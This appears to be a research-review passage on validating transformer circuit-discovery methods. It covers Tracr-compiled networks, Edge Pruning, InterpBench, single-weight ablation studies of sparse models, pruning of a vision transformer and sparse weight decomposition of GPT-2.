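RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, translates a RASP program directly into transformer weights, with no training. One example program, xproportion, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x:

1. Mark each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise.
2. At each position, average the marks over that token and all earlier ones.

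Tracr gives each intermediate result its own channels in the residual stream. The first step becomes a few neurons in an MLP block, which write the marks. The second becomes an attention head that attends equally to every token so far and averages the marks. On the input "x a x b", the network outputs 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The network has two layers, and the blocks that the program doesn't need write nothing, so the correct circuit can be worked out from the program.

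Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) tested the mask search from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* on this network and on a three-layer one that reverses a list. Edge Pruning puts a switch on each edge between components, such as the edge from an MLP block to the query of a later attention head. The switches can take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, which rounds them to 0 or 1 at the end. Components normally all read the same residual stream, so to control each edge separately, the method stores the earlier outputs individually and lets each component read its own selection. The search looks for a small set of edges that keeps the output close to the full model's.

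Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning with zero ablation here, and it recovered both circuits exactly. A learned mask can therefore find the true circuit even with zero ablation, which produced all of Drori's unfaithful circuits.

However, these networks are unusually easy cases. An unused block already outputs zero, so zero is the right replacement value for it. Each result has its own channels, so there are no large opposing contributions for a mask to separate. The networks also have no backup heads and no machinery for other tasks that a search could reuse.

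The search also has far fewer circuits to choose from. If we count one attention head per layer, with separate edges into its query, key and value, a two-layer network has 23 possible edges. That gives about 8.4 million subsets, so picking one takes 23 bits, compared with 111 bits to pick ten nodes out of 10,000. Exact recovery is unlikely to be luck, but success in such a small space is weak evidence about a search through thousands of nodes. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit can match a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent the computation behind them.

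### More realistic networks with known circuits

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes how InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, starts from a network compiled by Tracr and trains a new transformer to carry out the same computation with the same circuit. The new network's circuit is still known, but its weights look more like those of an ordinary trained model.

The training method runs the new network on one input, replaces a node's activation with its value on another input, and trains the network to give the answer that the program would give after the same swap. It also swaps nodes outside the intended circuit and trains the output to stay the same. This second rule makes the circuit known, but it also makes the network less likely to develop backups like those in GPT-2. A search that does well on InterpBench could still do poorly on networks with such backups.

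The tasks are also relatively simple, according to Mueller and colleagues, because people designed the circuits by hand. Bayat Makou and colleagues note the concern that results on synthetic networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* adds new pairs of models and tasks because InterpBench has too few to train a program to find circuits in unfamiliar networks. According to the paper, there is no known established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

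None of these benchmarks appears to include a weight-sparse model. The closest recent work, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), trains dense and weight-sparse transformers to predict steps in proofs written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. It compares circuits across five levels of sparsity, but the correct circuits are unknown. Its sparsest models also keep one weight in ten, about a hundred times the share that OpenAI's sparsest models keep.

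A useful benchmark would combine the two approaches and include a deliberate shortcut. We could train a weight-sparse network to follow a known program, then add a smaller route to the same answer and a third part that cancels that route's effect. If OpenAI's mask search returned the cancelled route, we would know it had found the shortcut. Varying the sizes of the two routes would show how much smaller the shortcut has to be before the search returns it instead of the program.

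### Ablating one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, in their July 2026 study of individual parameters, didn't look for circuits at all. They asked whether a person could understand when a single weight matters, on ordinary text and with the rest of the model intact. They tested OpenAI's sparse code model, one of Drori's sparse models, Drori's dense model and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. For each weight they sampled, the procedure was:

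1. Set the weight to zero, run the model over a large body of text, and find the positions where its predictions change most.
2. Show those positions to a language model, which proposes short rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a Python function that looks at the nearby tokens.
3. Turn the weight back on only where the rule holds, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. Turn it on only where the rule does *not* hold, and measure the repair again.

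The repair in the third step, which they call recovery, is

recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

A weight counts as interpretable if restoring it only where the rule holds repairs at least 75% of the damage from ablating it, restoring it only where the rule fails repairs at most 25%, and the rule holds at no more than half of all positions. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the rule is that the current token is "import" or "from". Ablating this weight everywhere changes the loss by only 0.00042 nats per token. Restoring it only at those tokens repairs all of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repairs none.

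The double condition excludes rules that pass only because they cover a lot of text. A rule that held at a random 40% of positions would recover about 40% of the damage and its opposite would recover about 60%, so the rule would fail both parts of the condition.

The language model proposes up to 100 rules per weight, so the best one could fit the original text by chance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore test it on text that the language model hasn't seen, and repeat the test on ten separate samples. In the sparse models, 12% to 31% of weights have a short rule that works, compared with close to zero in the dense models. A few percent of the dense models' weights passed a single test on new text, but almost none of them passed reliably.

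Scores depend less on the choice of text in the sparse models than in Pythia-70m. In the repeated tests, stable differences between weights account for about 85% to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m.

The order of the four models is more reliable than the exact percentages. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the share of interpretable weights by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order stayed the same. The rules can also refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that matters whenever the sentence is about a person would not count as interpretable, even though a reader could easily understand it.

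### Weights in the string circuit

Two of the neurons in this study, which detect double and single quotation marks, belong to OpenAI's string circuit. They still respond mainly to those marks when the whole model is running. Some of their input weights have clear rules of their own, such as a mark that opens a docstring, while others have no rule that works. The neurons' responses in the whole model are modest evidence for the circuit because, like the bracket attacks that worked on the unpruned model, they don't depend on ablating everything else.

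Another weight in the circuit turns out to have a function that OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover. It lowers the model's tendency to predict a closing mark while the string is still unfinished. To tell whether a mark opens or closes a string, a rule has to look at earlier tokens. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, but with a view of the previous eight tokens the score rose to 0.83. (The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the opposite rule's recovery.)

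OpenAI's prompts all end where the string should close, so the task tests which quote mark the model outputs, not when it closes the string. The mask therefore didn't have to preserve the timing. The circuit can correctly explain the choice of quote mark and still leave out part of what its own weights do in ordinary code.

A single neuron can combine many such functions. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron looks like a detector for verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 strongest in effect of its 86 nonzero input weights. Six raise the neuron's activation on verbs of speech, and three lower it on verbs of thought, such as "believed". Seven respond to punctuation, three to particular words or phrases, and one to "would" and "could". Not all of the 20 pass the test individually.

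These results support the claim that sparse training produces parts a person can understand. They can't validate a circuit found by pruning, because a circuit is also a claim about how the parts work together. In the made-up subject–verb example, ablating one of the latest-noun nodes in the original model upsets the cancellation, so the node's weights would matter in an obvious way after singular or plural nouns. Those weights could easily pass this test even though the circuit made from those nodes would still be a shortcut.

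Ablating one weight at a time can also miss important weights when other weights can compensate for their removal. Even a rule that perfectly describes when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight contributes to the answer.

### Pruning a vision transformer

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that sparse weights did not by themselves make the computation simpler in a transformer that classifies photographs. The main model, DeiT-III, was already trained. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, tending to choose those that were small or received weak inputs, and briefly retrained the rest.

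The remaining weights were more modular, meaning they split more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. To see whether the computation had also become simpler, Zhang used a mask search to find a circuit for each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator". Each circuit had to reproduce the model's decision about whether a photograph belonged to the class. Zhang then compared circuits that did this equally well.

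| | Original | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity above shuffled weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, as a share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of the remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Circuit's weights per 100 original weights | 22.8 | 7.3 | 2.5 |

The number of weights in the circuits falls by a factor of about three and then nine, but only because pruning removed weights everywhere. The circuits grow slightly when measured in nodes. At 70% sparsity, the circuit was smaller than the original model's in only 31 of the 100 classes. These results are a reason to be careful with OpenAI's sixteenfold difference in edges, although Drori mostly found smaller circuits when counting nodes too.

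The circuits seem to contain much of what the original model needs. Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without retraining, then restored the pruned weights inside a class's original circuit. This recovered 93% of the model's lost confidence in the correct class, while restoring as many weights from other circuits or from random nodes recovered at most 42%. For alligators, pruning reduced accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights returned it to 92%. But each circuit contains about 11,000 nodes, so the result shows that the search found the right region of the network, though it doesn't establish how the parts interact.

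### A nonsense task with photographs

Zhang's method avoids two problems that Drori identified, and the experiments behind those choices are independent evidence that the problems are real.

When Zhang trained circuits on labels instead of the model's decisions, the circuits could learn rules that the model doesn't follow. In one control, the circuit had to give photographs of one class the label of an unrelated class. With 19.0% of the original model's nodes, it reached 92.9% accuracy on new photographs. As in Drori's nonsense task, the mask had linked a distinction the model already made to an answer the model wouldn't give.

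Circuits trained on random labels scored 52.5%, close to chance, but this doesn't rule out memorisation. A mask that had memorised every training label would also score about 50% on new photographs, because random labels contain no rule that carries over from the training photographs.

The second problem is amplification by layernorm. Freezing the normalization scales lowered the accuracy of label-trained circuits by 22.6 percentage points in the original model, 19.2 at 70% sparsity and 11.3 at 90%. The original model's circuits relied on amplification most, so leaving it unrestricted would bias the comparison in favour of the pruned models. But exact freezing made some searches unstable, and nine circuits ended up with no nodes. Zhang instead divided by the larger of the original model's scale and the pruned model's own. This prevents amplification without letting activations grow out of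 control, and it might be worth trying on weight-sparse language models.

### Pruning a trained model or training it sparse

Zhang's result is compatible with that of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, because their models became sparse in different ways. Gao and colleagues limit the number of nonzero weights during training, so the model can develop a method that needs few connections. Zhang removes weights from a model trained without that limit. Zhang suggests that this explains the different results, but hasn't tested the explanation by training the same vision model with sparse weights from scratch. Zhang's models also keep at least one weight in ten, far more than OpenAI's sparsest. The tasks differ too, and recognising an alligator probably takes more computation than choosing a quotation mark.

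A third approach rewrites a trained model's weights in a sparse form. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced each attention and MLP weight matrix W in GPT-2 small, 48 in all, with a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Information passes from A to B through new units, each with few connections. They then trained the nonzero values further and compared the result with a model trained sparse from the start. Both models had 26.77 million nonzero weights in those matrices and nearly the same loss on text, 3.44 and 3.45.

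On two of the four tasks, choosing between numbers and choosing a pronoun, circuits from the model trained sparse and the rewritten GPT-2 were broadly comparable. On the indirect-object and docstring tasks, ablating the circuits in the model trained sparse had almost no effect on its score or even improved it, so those circuits weren't necessary. By the same test, the circuits from the rewritten GPT-2 were necessary on all four tasks.

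This result is a reason not to assume that sparse training always yields necessary circuits, but it doesn't directly test OpenAI's method. Yan and colleagues ranked units by estimated effect instead of learning a mask. Their sparse model also kept about a third of its weights and had no limit on its activations. The model may have had duplicate routes to the answer, or it may have been too poor at these two tasks for an ablation to make it much worse.
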